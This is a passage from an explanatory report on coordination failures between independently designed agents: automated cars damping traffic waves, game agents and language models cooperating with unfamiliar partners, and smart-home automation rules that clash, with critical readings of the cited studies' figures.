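Each car multiplies the dip in speed it receives by some factor, so a few cars that shrink the dip can offset many that enlarge it. A car that removes 80 per cent of a dip cancels the effect of nearly nine cars that each enlarge it by 20 per cent.

A car can absorb a wave by holding a steady speed. Suppose the car in front alternates between 4 and 8 metres a second, spending 10 seconds at each. A follower that keeps to 6 metres a second falls 20 metres further behind during each fast spell and recovers the distance during each slow one. If it starts with 20 metres to spare, it never has to brake, and the wave doesn't reach the cars behind it. Its average speed is the same as that of the car in front.

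Raphael Stern and colleagues ran three experiments with a single controlled car among human drivers on a ring road, reported in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). They compared traffic under control with the waves that had formed without it.

| Experiment | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
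| B | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The review *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a run in which heavy braking fell by 98 per cent. The wave came back when a human took over the controlled car, which is good evidence that the car had caused the improvement. But a single-lane ring is the easiest place to smooth traffic, because nobody can overtake or move into the gap the steady car leaves.

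In November 2022, an academic consortium called CIRCLES tried wave damping on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Over five days it put 100 Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s into busy traffic, according to INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023). The cars came from three makers but ran the consortium's control software, so the trial tested one coordinated fleet among human drivers and did not show how rival companies' systems would interact.

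Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, studied the effect of a single controlled car in one of the highway's four lanes. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic and showed smaller swings in speed and smaller speed differences between vehicles. This extends the ring result to a road where other drivers can change lanes, although researchers cannot rerun the same highway traffic without the controlled car.

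The project's larger claims should be treated with more caution. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page says the trial demonstrated that automated cars can smooth traffic waves when they make up about 5 per cent of traffic. CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)* says smoother traffic could provide energy savings of 10 per cent or more, but does not present this as a result of the trial.

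### Lane changes by self-interested cars

The controlled cars in these trials worked to benefit traffic as a whole. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, asked whether cars trained to increase their own speed could also improve traffic for everyone. They simulated a three-lane ring road 1 km long, at four traffic densities and with automated cars making up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of vehicles. The automated cars learned when to change lanes by trial and error, with each receiving a reward for its own speed and a penalty for every lane change. A standard formula controlled how every vehicle followed the one in front.

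The automated cars learned to change lanes less often and to gather in the middle and left lanes. Human-driven cars changed lanes more, and many moved to the right. Grouping the automated cars saved space because they were assumed to need a gap of at least 1 second behind each other and 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven car, while human drivers always needed 1.5 seconds. At 25 metres a second, an automated car behind another automated car takes up 12.5 metres less road than a human-driven car would.

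Maximum flow exceeded that of the simulator's ordinary lane-changing program by 90 vehicles an hour per lane when a quarter of the cars were automated, by 130 when half were, and by 98 when three quarters were. Chen and colleagues estimate that human drivers received about 65 per cent of the benefit.

Chen and colleagues' claim that everyone gains depends on counting average speeds up to 4 per cent lower than before as no loss. Without that allowance, they would not have found a gain for both groups in all 12 combinations of density and automated share. They also compared only group averages, so individual cars could have lost more. They treated traffic as being in a Nash equilibrium if speeds and gaps stayed nearly constant for at least 20 seconds, which does not establish that no car could do better by driving differently. The cars were also not purely selfish, because the penalty for changing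 lanes was partly meant to reflect the disturbance to other traffic.

The short gaps are also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues justify them by assuming that automated cars can communicate with each other, which very few cars on the road can do. The Hungarian tests suggest that without communication, short gaps can enlarge dips and lose much of the extra flow.

All the automated cars in the simulation belonged to one company and used the same decision program. Chen and colleagues leave the study of fleets from several companies to future work. Different companies' programs might tend to use different lanes, or keep longer gaps behind other companies' cars than behind their own. Either would reduce the space saved by grouping automated cars together.

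## Agents that must cooperate without having trained together, 2010 to 2026

The automated cars in Chen and colleagues' simulation all used the same decision program. On a real road, an automated car also meets cars running software it never encountered in training. Researchers have mostly studied this situation in games, where they can pair any two programs thousands of times and compare the scores.

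### Why a good strategy can fail with a stranger

In a strictly competitive two-player game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can prepare for every opponent at once. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anybody. Hammond and colleagues explain that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a minimum result even if the opponent departs from the equilibrium. The designers of a chess program therefore don't need to know who will play against it.

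Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road and each keeps to one side. Each scores 1 point if they pass each other and 0 if they don't.

| | Second car keeps left | Second car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First car keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First car keeps right | 0 | 1 |

The two cells with a 1 are both Nash equilibria, and no outcome is better than either. A program that always keeps left scores 1 with partners that keep left and 0 with partners that keep right. Its training results would not reveal this problem if all its training partners kept left. A program that picked a side at random would score 1/2 on average with any partner, which is safer but much worse than following a shared convention.

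### Learning about a teammate by watching

Peter Stone and three co-authors described the general problem in 2010 and named it ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. For example, a robot might join an existing group of robots for a game of football.

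Early work assumed that an agent joining a team knew how its teammates behaved, according to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023). In later methods, the agent had to work this out during play. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes two common methods. The agent can compare what it sees with past games and reuse the actions that worked best then, or it can start from a list of teammate types and estimate which type it has met.

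Suppose a car's software recognises two types of stranger at a one-lane bridge. In any given second, a patient car stays put with probability 0.9 and a pushy one with probability 0.4. The software considers both types equally likely at first. If the other car has not moved after three seconds, the probability that it is patient is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.4³) = 0.92

and the software can reasonably set off. However, a car programmed to wait exactly three seconds and then go would look patient until the moment it moved. The method also needs those three seconds, which two cars meeting at a blind corner do not have.

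### How practice with copies creates private codes

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner at the first meeting, without having trained together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which learning method independent designers should use if they could agree only on the method. They gave the example of driverless cars from several firms. The problem is easier than ad hoc teamwork in one respect, because the partner has also been prepared to work with unfamiliar agents.

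The usual way to train game programs is self-play, in which a program learns by controlling all the players. Self-play produced superhuman chess, Go and poker programs. In a cooperative game, however, copies of the program can settle on any code that works between them. Cui, Hu and colleagues call these arbitrary conventions "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022).

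Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order of rank. A perfect game scores 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints that point out all the cards of one colour or rank in their hand. Hints are limited, and the game ends after three mistakes. A hint is more useful if it carries a second meaning. As *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains, "blue" can tell a partner to play the leftmost card. A partner that does not know this code learns only which cards are blue from the hint.

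In the card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard the first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Both had learned with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the best learning method for Hanabi. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four versions of the method and had every pair trained with the same version play 10,000 games.

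| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| The same, with practice at predicting whether cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in the first column, the only one that a developer testing a product alone would see. The strangers were also fairly similar to each other, since they had learned by the same method and differed only in neural network design and the random numbers used in training.

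### Training against relabelled partners

Other-Play, the addition in the second and fourth rows, prevents many private codes from forming. Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies in self-play soon agree on a lever worth 1, but separately trained pairs may agree on different ones. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one both can identify without prior agreement, so they do best to pull it and score 0.9.

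An agent trained with Other-Play finds the tenth lever because its training partner sees the game with the labels shuffled. The training program maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. The nine equal levers can trade places under φ, so agreeing on the third one no longer works. The tenth lever always stays where it is because its payoff is different.

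The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, and Other-Play relabels them during training. If an agent hints blue, its partner may see the hint as green or red, so a special meaning for blue is useless. Agents can still develop codes that work under any relabelling, and one trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with larger networks developed more varied strategies and scored lower with agents they had not trained with.

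Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. This suggests that Other-Play training helps with partners who did not prepare in the same way, but the people were not expert players and the researchers call the result preliminary.

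Other-Play requires a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabelings that leave the game unchanged. The list is easy to write for cards, but Cui and colleagues point out that finding symmetries is computationally hard in general. They avoid this by training a series of agents, each to play well with the one before it. Agents can also discover symmetries themselves, as in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025). Agents trained with only 11 discovered relabelings cooperated well with agents they had not trained with, although the colours in Hanabi can be rearranged in 120 ways.

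Most of these tests used one team's code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Other-Play also works when agents are programmed differently. The team built 22 versions that differed in details such as the type of network and the learning schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded half because the agents played poorly even with their own training partners. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents from the remaining 11 versions averaged 4.89 points with partners they hadn't trained with from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

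That result is encouraging for companies that might agree on a training method while keeping their code secret. But one team chose all the variations and built them on the same underlying algorithm, so code from real competitors would differ more. The companies would also have to agree to use Other-Play. Hu and colleagues prove that in a game without meaningful labels, if one side uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. A company therefore has a reason to adopt the method once others have, but little reason to adopt it first.

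### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

In Hanabi, all players share one score. The two restaurant assistants that grabbed tables had partly opposed interests and faced what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In the version printed in *LOQA* (2024), two prisoners each serve 1 year if they cooperate with each other and 2 years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 3 years. Defecting always saves the defector a year, so both defect.

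Cooperating can be the better choice if the same two players meet repeatedly. Tit-for-tat is a strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates serves 10 years in prison over ten rounds, while one who always defects serves 18.

A simple learning program can miss this because it treats the other player's strategy as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method called LOLA that allows for the other player's learning. Instead of maximising its reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), the first program maximises

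V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers that determine the behaviour of the first and second programs, and Δθ₂ is the change the second program will make to θ₂ at its next learning step. That change depends on θ₁, because the second program learns from how the first responds to it. If the first program answers defection with defection, the second will learn to defect less, and LOLA counts this as a benefit of retaliating.

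According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), two programs that both used LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat. Each usually cooperated after the other had cooperated and defected after it had defected. This let the self-interested programs reach the outcome that was best for both without any change to their objectives.

LOLA's assumptions may not hold with unfamiliar programs. It requires θ₂, or an estimate of it from the other program's behaviour. It also assumes that the other program is a simple learner, so its predictions are inconsistent when both programs use LOLA. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, describes such programs as "arrogant" because each assumes it can steer the other without having to adapt in return. On the road, retaliating against a rival car's pushy merging could also change that car's later behaviour only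 if its software learned from the encounter.

Tests with unfamiliar partners can show whether learned cooperation depends on such assumptions. Hammond and colleagues cite Melting Pot, a collection of games released in 2021 to test trained agents with co-players they have not met.

### An ambulance and two rulebooks

To simulate clashing emergency-vehicle rules, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained one on American rules, which in their version tell drivers to move to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to move to the left. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers used for training, and people checked them.

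In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A third model described the scene in words, and the two drivers each chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The researchers counted a simulation as a failure if the drivers' choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, often because the drivers moved to different sides, while a pair of untuned models failed in 2 of 40.

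Forty simulations are enough to show that the difference is not luck, if the scenes were reasonably varied. A standard calculation puts the long-run failure rate between about 62 and 88 per cent for the tuned pair and between 1 and 17 per cent for the untuned pair. The cause is less clear, because the untuned drivers were copies of one model and so had the advantage of a familiar partner. A pair tuned to the same country's rules would have been a better comparison, because it would show whether the tuning itself did any damage.

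The experiment shows that two drivers can each follow a sensible rule and together block an ambulance, but its 77.5 per cent failure rate is not an estimate for real traffic. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out complex sensors and continuous steering, and carmakers can program their cars with the rules of the country where they drive. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model might detect the other car's movement and adjust.

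### Language models and arbitrary signals

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems become better at predicting each other. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested much newer language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* and found no reliable improvement of this kind.

In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to name the animal. The team earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points, or signal with a light bulb without losing any. She can also end the game and earn 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point. The players have never agreed on what the light means.

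If p is the probability that Alice and Bob give the light the same meaning, signalling and guessing earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points. This is more than the certain 5 points from removing the wall only if p is above 3/4. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so p is about 1/2 between strangers, and Alice should remove the wall.

Hayler and colleagues told the models they would play with independently developed partners, but mixed pairs still scored well below 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on to signal a cat. In one game, it wrote that the choice was arbitrary before settling on that code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described the opposite code as natural and guessed a dog. Several other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information.

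Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. Among larger models, capability had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stronger model will be a better partner. The game was deliberately simple, however, so the results do not refute the expectation that miscoordination will decline.

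Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse, even though copies should tend towards the same code. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time without this instruction but only about 5 per cent of the time with it, and otherwise just turned on the light.

### When words help and when they mislead

Other-Play ignores the names of things, but people often use names to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark. Language models can do something similar. In one game, models wrote programs that earned nearly perfect scores with unfamiliar partners by matching letters to numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. An agent trained by Other-Play would have chosen a safer option that scored less.

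Words can also suggest several codes. In the cat and dog game, some programs used alphabetical order to pair "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In another game, two players had to choose the same lever, and could meet at one that paid slightly more than the others or at one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever.

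Hayler and colleagues also gave all the models the same written principle, which was to avoid any strategy that relied on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With this principle, models in the cat and dog game consistently removed the wall. When the researchers paired models with copies of themselves, failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. A shorter principle found by automated search worked even better for Grok.

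Companies would find it easier to agree on a principle like this than on a separate convention for every situation. They also would not need access to a rival's model, only the same few sentences in each system's instructions. However, for models that wrote programs in advance, the principle narrowed the gap between scores with familiar partners and scores with strangers in only two games, the cat and dog game and the red arrow game. It also made some agents too cautious. They kept taking the safe option in games where players could have built up a shared code as they played.

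### Mixed teams of language models

Language models may lose fewer points than older game programs when they play with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 points, below experienced human players. The study also put one Grok 3 Mini player in teams otherwise made up of OpenAI's o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. A Grok player that took only a fifth of the turns added about 1.7 points.

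This is very different from the self-play agents' fall from 23.97 to 2.52. It may be because language models are trained on much of the same human writing, including advice on how to play Hanabi, and so begin with similar conventions. They also scored far lower than the self-play agents with familiar partners, so their scores had less room to fall. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models. One research team also gave all the players instructions in the same format. Hayler and colleagues object to tests of this sort because independent developers are unlikely to share such a set-up. In their own small version of Hanabi, most failures arose because one model relied on a convention that its partner did not follow.

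Agents can still cooperate poorly when they are free to talk. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. In the paired tests, each model saw about half of the squares, and the two had to agree on every move. They could talk freely for up to 50 turns. Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than it did alone with the same two half-maps, although the pair had the same information between them.

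Many difficulties came from unspoken conventions. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was not apparent at first. Pairs of different models had more disagreements than pairs of copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

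The model that sent the first message often determined how the conversation went. When OpenAI's o3 opened a conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a complete solution. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, they averaged 0.62, partly because o3 copied its partner's vague style. Two weaker models did substantially better on the maze when o3 wrote only their opening message, which explained the coordinates and asked for the missing squares. Bringing o3 in later helped less. These models were from 2025, and current ones may explain themselves better. A company that runs a weaker model could cheaply use a stronger one for just the first message, but it cannot ensure that its system will go first.

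## Smart home devices that work against each other, 2010s to 2026

Unlike the language models in the maze tests, household devices from different makers often cannot ask each other questions. They may affect each other only through the warmth, light or air of a room. A device can do exactly what its owner asked and still undo what another device has done.

### Feature interaction in telephone networks

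Telephone engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when phone companies were adding new services to their networks, and called it feature interaction. For example, a customer might have both call waiting, which plays a tone when a second caller rings during a conversation, and a forwarding service, which sends calls to another number when the line is busy. Each works well alone, but when a second call comes in, the exchange cannot follow both instructions.

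The two services may also belong to different people. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the family phone to an expensive chat line, and the child's friend forwards his own phone to that line. The child can now reach the chat line by calling the friend. The child never dials the blocked number, so both the block and the forwarding are working as intended.

*Understanding and Automatically Detecting Conflicting Interactions between Smart Home IoT Applications* (Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody can find conflicts between smart home programs during development, because separate developers write the programs and the householder combines them. A phone company, by contrast, could test its own services together and decide which took precedence. Earlier research on automated homes had assumed broader programs, such as a single one for all the lighting, which leave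 less room for conflict.

### How two household rules clash

Most home automation consists of rules with a trigger, an optional condition and an action. For example, a rule might turn on the hall light (the action) when a sensor detects movement (the trigger) at night (the condition). Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, classified clashes between rules by whether one rule's action disturbs another's trigger, condition or action. The examples in the table are theirs.

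| Kind of clash | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite commands | When the television comes on, one rule opens the window if the room is hot and another shuts it if it is raining | On a hot, wet day, the window may end up open or shut |
| Opposed effects | One rule turns on a heater, and another opens the window because the room is dark | The room loses heat |
| Unwanted trigger | The owner turns on the television remotely before coming home, and this sets off the rule that opens the window | An empty house has an open window |
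| Self-cancelling action | Turning on the air conditioner pushes electricity use over a limit, and another rule turns it off | The room stays hot |
| Loop | Lights come on below 30 lux (a unit of brightness) and go off above 50 lux | The lights keep flashing |
| Blocked condition | A night-time rule turns off a lamp that a burglar alarm rule checks | The alarm may miss a break-in |

Chi and colleagues programmed the two television rules and ran them together. Sometimes only one command took effect, and sometimes both did, in either order. The rules conflict only when heat and rain coincide, so a family could have both programs for months before noticing anything wrong.

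Some conflicts between smart home rules depend on facts that the rules don't include. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that sets off a motion sensor in the hall. Under one rule, movement there means somebody is at home, and another rule unlocks the front door when somebody is at home during the day, so the vacuum cleaner can cause the door to unlock while the flat is empty. In another example, a rule turns off a smart plug at night to save energy, which cuts the power to a security camera connected to that plug.

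A program can also fail because its record of a device's state is out of date. Trimananda and colleagues found a humidity program that starts a fan in damp air and records that the fan is on. If the owner then turns the fan off through another program, the record still lists it as on, so the humidity program never starts it again.

### A heater and a window that undo each other

One loop that Marghalani and colleagues describe involves a heater and a motorised window. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one company's heater turns on when the room falls to 20°C and off at 23°C, while another company's window opens at 22°C and shuts at 19°C. The heater warms the room by 1 degree every 5 minutes when the window is shut, but the room cools by 1 degree every 10 minutes when the window is open, even with the heater on.

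| Minutes | Room temperature | Window | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20°C | Shut | Comes on |
| 10 | 22°C | Opens | On |
| 40 | 19°C | Shuts | On |
| 55 | 22°C | Opens | On |
| 85 | 19°C | Shuts | On |

The room never reaches 23°C, so the heater never stops. If the window stayed shut and the room lost 1 degree every 20 minutes with the heater off, the heater would run for 15 minutes and then stay off for 60, so it would be on a fifth of the time. The open window therefore makes the heater use five times as much electricity without making the room any warmer.

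Neither the heater nor the window is faulty, and either maker could have tested its own product for years without seeing the loop. Setting the window to open at 24°C instead of 22°C would end the loop, because the heater would switch off before the window opened.

Whether a smart heater and a smart window that work against each other are in conflict, in the sense used by Hammond and colleagues, depends on what the people in the house want. If one person owns both devices and wants a comfortable room at a low cost, the devices serve the same goal and have only failed to coordinate. If one flatmate set up the heater for warmth and another set up the window for fresh air, their goals may differ, and somebody has to decide how to balance warmth against fresh air.

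Research on smart homes rarely separates clashes that a better setting could fix from those that reflect a disagreement between people. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) uses "conflict" for any undesirable situation that arises when devices operate at the same time and place. It also lists many other names for the same problems, including interference, rule interactions and inter-rule vulnerabilities. The studies below therefore count clashes without showing how many are of each kind.

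### How many programs clash

Trimananda and colleagues collected 198 official programs and 69 from other developers for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. These make 35,511 possible pairs, from which the researchers picked out 2,844 cases where two programs might affect each other. At least two researchers read the code for each case and settled any disagreement by discussion.

| How the two programs could meet | Cases examined | Cases that clash | Share |
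|---|---|---|---|
| They use the same device | 1,438 | 829 | 57.6% |
| One affects the other's sensor through light, movement, water or sound | 325 | 294 | 90.5% |
| They use the home's shared "Home", "Away" or "Night" setting | 1,081 | 124 | 11.5% |

The highest figure is the least certain because the researchers assumed that every lamp stood close enough to a light sensor to affect it, and that every robot cleaner passed the motion sensor. In a real home, many would not. Some clashes may also be intentional. The researchers counted a clash if one program turned on a light and another turned it off when nobody was moving, but a householder may have installed both programs for that purpose.

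The shares also apply only to programs that could interact. The 1,247 clashes are about 3.5 per cent of all possible pairs. A household that picked ten of the programs at random would have 45 pairs and could expect one or two clashes. Real households choose programs for the devices they own, so more of their programs probably share a device.

The team also built IoTCheck, a tool that runs two programs through possible sequences of events and looks for contradictory commands. Because it runs the programs' own code, each clash it reports can occur, though the householder may not mind it. It found 54 clashes that the researchers had missed when reading the code. However, it did not simulate physical effects such as light reaching a sensor, and in hundreds of cases it ran out of time or memory before checking every sequence.

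In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Wang, Datta and colleagues studied IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a web service that connects devices and online accounts from many companies. They collected 315,393 ready-made rules. Because they had no data on which rules people used together, they assembled imaginary households according to how often people had installed each rule. Sixty-six per cent of these households had at least one potentially harmful combination of rules.

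That figure is less reliable than the SmartThings counts because the households were imaginary and the researchers had to infer from short descriptions which rules could affect each other. Their text-analysis program removed 72 per cent of the false links between rules, but the rest could make the problem look more common than it is.

Chi and colleagues tested every pairing of 90 SmartThings programs with their tool, HomeGuard, and found a chain of three programs that can unlock a door when a sensor detects movement. The first, written for curling irons, turns on a set of sockets when the sensor detects movement. The second changes the home's mode when a switch comes on, and the third restores the locks to whatever state goes with that mode. A burglar who could fool the motion sensor could therefore unlock the door without touching the lock.

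### A week in two real homes

Those studies looked at programs, but *Detecting and Handling IoT Interaction Threats in Multi-Platform Multi-Control-Channel Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and Du, 2023) observed a flat with one resident and a house with two. The homes had 44 devices and used five platforms between them, including Amazon's Alexa, SmartThings and IFTTT. The residents lived normally for a week while the researchers recorded every command. The table gives five of the eleven combinations the researchers followed.

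| Pair of rules | Times each rule ran | Clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom light comes on with movement between 9 am and 11 pm (SmartThings); comes on with movement at any hour (Alexa) | 79 and 461 | 382 |
| Kitchen heater comes on with movement (IFTTT); goes off with movement if the room is above 72°F (SmartThings) | 785 and 214 | 214 |
| Living room lights come on when it is dim (SmartThings); go off when it is bright and nobody is moving (openHAB) | 25 and 19 | 12 |
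| Front door unlocks when the resident arrives; locks at 11 pm (both SmartThings) | 6 and 7 | 6 |
| Heater comes on at 6 pm (Alexa); window opens above 75°F (IFTTT) | 7 and 1 | 1 |

The bedroom rule with limited hours was presumably meant to keep the light off at night, but the Alexa rule defeated it 382 times in a week. In the kitchen, a single movement on a warm day triggered one command to turn the heater on and another to turn it off. These two pairs account for 93 per cent of the 639 clashes, so the total is a poor measure of how many different problems a home has.

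The researchers supplied the devices and chose the programs, some of which they modelled on examples in earlier papers. The week's results therefore show how often a bad combination misfires once somebody has installed it, but not how many homes have one.

This example shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. A detector that reads only the rules will warn about the living room lights, and the warning is correct in that a loop can occur. But the lights looped in only 6 of the 192 combinations of starting conditions that the researchers checked. A householder warned in all 192 would find the warning wrong 97 per cent of the time.

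Two older detectors made opposite errors about the heater and the window. HomeGuard ruled out the heater rule triggering the window rule, because the first runs only when the home is not in energy-saving mode and the second only when it is. But someone can change the mode while the room is warming up. The other detector, IoTSafe, gave too many warnings. It relied on an earlier test of whether the heater could warm the room enough to open the window. In the recorded week, it warned all seven times the heater came on, but the window opened only once.

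The researchers' own system, IoTMediator, made no errors in either test. It monitors the devices' actual state and reports a clash when one occurs. This is easier than predicting a clash, but it means a householder gets no warning before buying the window opener.

### Language models that run or check a home

Language models could make clashes between devices easier to create, because people can ask for automation in ordinary speech without reading a rule. They also introduce clashes between one person's own preferences. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes IoTGPT, a home assistant based on a language model. The assistant can choose badly when these preferences conflict, for instance when a user cares more about quiet than about temperature. The study leaves this problem to future work. Its participants used the system for only about an hour,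 so it does not show what happens as requests accumulate over months.

A language model can also look for clashes. Marghalani and colleagues built a simulated building with 70 flats and 203 rules adapted from public collections and official documentation. By their count, 88 of the rules (43 per cent) were part of a clash, and 31 flats had none. They compared models given only the text of the rules with one that was also given a map of the home, showing which room each device was in, what it affected and what powered it.

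| Method | Clashing rules found, out of 88 | False alarms, out of 115 sound rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, text only | 42 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the map | 70 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text only, with three example clashes | 62 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the map and three example clashes | 79 | 20 |

The map clearly helps, since the same model missed 46 clashing rules without it and 18 with it. Marghalani and colleagues' claim that examples barely help a model without a map fits poorly with their own numbers. Given three examples, Claude found 20 more clashing rules from text alone, though it also raised 8 more false alarms.

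Even with the map but no examples, the model found only 16 of 31 clashes that work through temperature, light or air, compared with 34 of 38 direct contradictions. Somebody also has to draw up the map, and few householders will. A language model can trace the path from the vacuum cleaner to the front door only if the map records that the cleaner sets off the hall sensor. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may guess more of these links without a map.

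The system also proposes repairs, such as adding a condition so that two rules cannot run together. It is not allowed to delete rules, and it changes nothing until the user approves. However, it wrongly flagged 20 of 115 sound rules, so some of its proposed repairs would change rules that already worked.

### What Matter makes common

Matter is a standard that Apple, Google, Amazon, Samsung and other companies developed together and first released in 2022. It gives each type of device a common description and set of commands, so a controller from one company can recognise another company's thermostat, read the temperature and set a new target without brand-specific software. The common descriptions also make it easier to build a map of the home.

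Matter also lets several companies' controllers operate the same device, so a family can use Alexa in the kitchen and an iPhone in the bedroom. This makes it easier to send opposite commands. The owner can decide which controllers may operate a lock or a heater, but if two permitted controllers send different commands, both are valid, and the standard has no rule for whose goal should prevail.

The descriptions also omit some of the information a detector would need. A smart plug's description can identify it as a plug without showing that the security camera depends on it. A heater and a window opener can both follow the standard perfectly and still get stuck in the loop described above, because every command in that loop is correct.

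### Priorities, a central controller or negotiation

The simplest remedy is a fixed order of priority. It would help in an example from Trimananda and colleagues, in which one program unlocks the front door when a detector senses smoke and another locks it when somebody leaves. If a person carrying a tracking tag runs out of a burning house, the second program may lock the door while others are still inside.

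The usual way to manage a shared resource is to give one program exclusive use of it until that program finishes. This could make things worse here, because the program that locks the door might keep control for as long as the person was away, preventing the smoke alarm from unlocking it. A rule that gives fire safety priority over security solves the problem. Trimananda and colleagues think that letting users rank programs, and letting programs specify how long a change should last, would resolve many conflicts over whether a house is set to "Home" or "Away".

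Priorities are less useful when the right answer depends on the order of events. In the flat that Chi, Zeng and Du studied, the door unlocked when the resident arrived and locked at 11 pm. Both rules were useful on most evenings, but if the resident came home at midnight, the door unlocked and stayed unlocked. A general ban on contradictory commands would make matters worse by disabling one of the rules even on ordinary evenings.

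Makers might also abuse a ranking if they could label their own products' commands. Many would have a reason to choose "safety", just as a car at Dresner and Stone's junction could gain by claiming to be an ambulance. So the householder or the platform would have to assign the ranks.

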